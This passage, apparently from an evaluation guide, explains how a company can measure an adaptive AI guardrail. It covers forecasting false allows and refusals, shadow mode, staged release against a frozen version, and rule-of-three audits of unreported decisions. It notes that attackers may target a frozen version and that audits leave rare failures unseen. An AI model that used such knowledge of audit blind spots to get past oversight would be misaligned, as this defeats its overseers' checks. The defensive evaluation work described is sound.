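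False allows are harder to measure. If only five occur in 100,000 decisions, an audit of 5,000 of those decisions will probably find none, so the company can't estimate how often people report them. It should run the simulation with several reporting rates, such as 0%, 2% and 20%, and publish a forecast for each. If the forecasts differ greatly, the simulation can't support a precise claim about false allows.

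Before May begins, the company writes down its forecast and its scoring method. The forecast should cover false allows, false refusals, the number of reports and the time the guardrail takes to correct a new error, each with a range from repeated runs of the simulation. The company should also record a simple alternative forecast, such as that May will be the same as April.

Suppose the simulation forecasts 1,300 to 1,700 false refusals in May, and a simple alternative forecast reuses April's count of 2,000. An audit of 5,000 decisions from May then finds 120 false refusals, which implies about 2,400 for the whole month, give or take 400. The simulation's forecast has failed, and the simple alternative was closer.

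To find out why, the evaluator can rerun the simulation on a labelled sample of May's cases. If the result rises to about 2,300, the main problem was that the traffic changed. If it stays near 1,500, the simulated reports or updates are probably wrong. The evaluator could then compare the simulated reports with the real ones to separate these two causes. After changing the simulation to fit May, the evaluator needs data from a later month to test it.

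### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a new guardrail evaluates live cases while the old one still makes the decisions. Uber runs every new policy in shadow mode before release. *Persona Guardrail* warns that the disagreement rate between the two policies is not an error rate, because either or both could be wrong.

Suppose two guardrails disagree on 300 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers side with the new one on 200 of them. The new guardrail then makes 100 fewer errors. To estimate how many errors each guardrail makes in total, reviewers also have to check some of the 9,700 cases where the two agree. If they find ten errors in a random sample of 970, both guardrails are wrong on about 100 of the 9,700. The old guardrail's error rate is then about 3% and the new one's about 2%.

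Reviewers may need help with large samples. At Uber, a stronger language model first labels each case without access to the guardrail's decision. People then check the cases where the two results differ, plus a sample of those where they match.

Shadow mode can't show how users would react, because they never see the new guardrail's decisions. This is a particular problem for a guardrail that learns from reports. If the new guardrail would have refused a legitimate email that the old one allowed, nobody complains, and the new guardrail gets no correction. It does receive complaints about the old guardrail's mistakes, including some it would not have made. The company can use shadow mode to check decisions, but it should not treat the resulting learning curve as a forecast for live use.

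### Staged release with a frozen version

The next step is to let the guardrail act for a small share of users, such as 5%, and to increase the share only if the results meet limits the company set in advance. A comparison group should use a frozen version, which starts identical but never learns. The company should randomly assign whole teams, rather than individual cases, to the two versions. Otherwise, the same employee would encounter both, and a reaction to one could affect the results of the other.

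Comparison with the frozen version separates the effect of learning from other changes. Suppose both versions start with a false refusal rate of 2.0%, and over two months the adaptive guardrail's rate falls to 1.2% while the frozen version's falls to 1.5%. Easier traffic or more experienced users probably account for 0.5 percentage points of the adaptive guardrail's drop, and learning for the other 0.3. Without the frozen version, the company might attribute all 0.8 points to learning.

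The comparison is less reliable for attacks. Attackers may concentrate on the frozen version because it keeps the same weaknesses, which would make learning look more valuable than it is. The company also can't leave a group exposed to a serious attack for the sake of an experiment, so in an emergency it should fix the frozen version, record the date, and start a new comparison from that date.

Uber keeps the same fixed copy of a policy through shadow mode and limited release, and it can restore the previous policy if something goes wrong. A company releasing a guardrail that learns during deployment also needs to save regular copies of the guardrail's memory or weights, so that it can restore a recent version. The GPT-4o episode also suggests that reviewers' concerns should be grounds for stopping a release, even when the metrics look good. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases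 over such concerns.

### Auditing unreported decisions

Throughout the release, reviewers should check a random sample of decisions that nobody reported. Suppose they check n cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% confidence level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll apply the same reasoning in reverse to show that a failure has to occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

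| Cases audited without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% |

Ruling out a false allow rate above five in 100,000 decisions would take 60,000 audits without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 2,000 hours of work. If the reviewers find one failure, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of audits.

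Reviewers can check fewer decisions if they concentrate on the risky ones. Suppose 5% of all decisions allow a file to leave the company. If reviewers check 3,000 of these at random and find no leaks, the leak rate within this group is at most about 0.1%, so these leaks make up at most about 0.005% of all decisions. The company still needs to check a smaller sample of the other decisions, in case harm occurs where it didn't expect any.

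The rule assumes that the sample is random, that the cases are independent and that reviewers recognise every failure. If reviewers recognise only 80% of failures, the limit becomes 3/(0.8n), which for 3,000 cases is 0.125% instead of 0.1%. If many of the cases come from one conversation or one attack, the sample is equivalent to fewer than 3,000 independent cases.

The limit also applies only to the period and versions the reviewers checked. If the guardrail changes every day, a month's audit averages over about 30 versions, and the latest could be much worse than that average. Reviewers could check extra cases after each large update, but a day's sample will rarely be big enough to rule out a rare failure. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its own tests does not establish reliability across settings.
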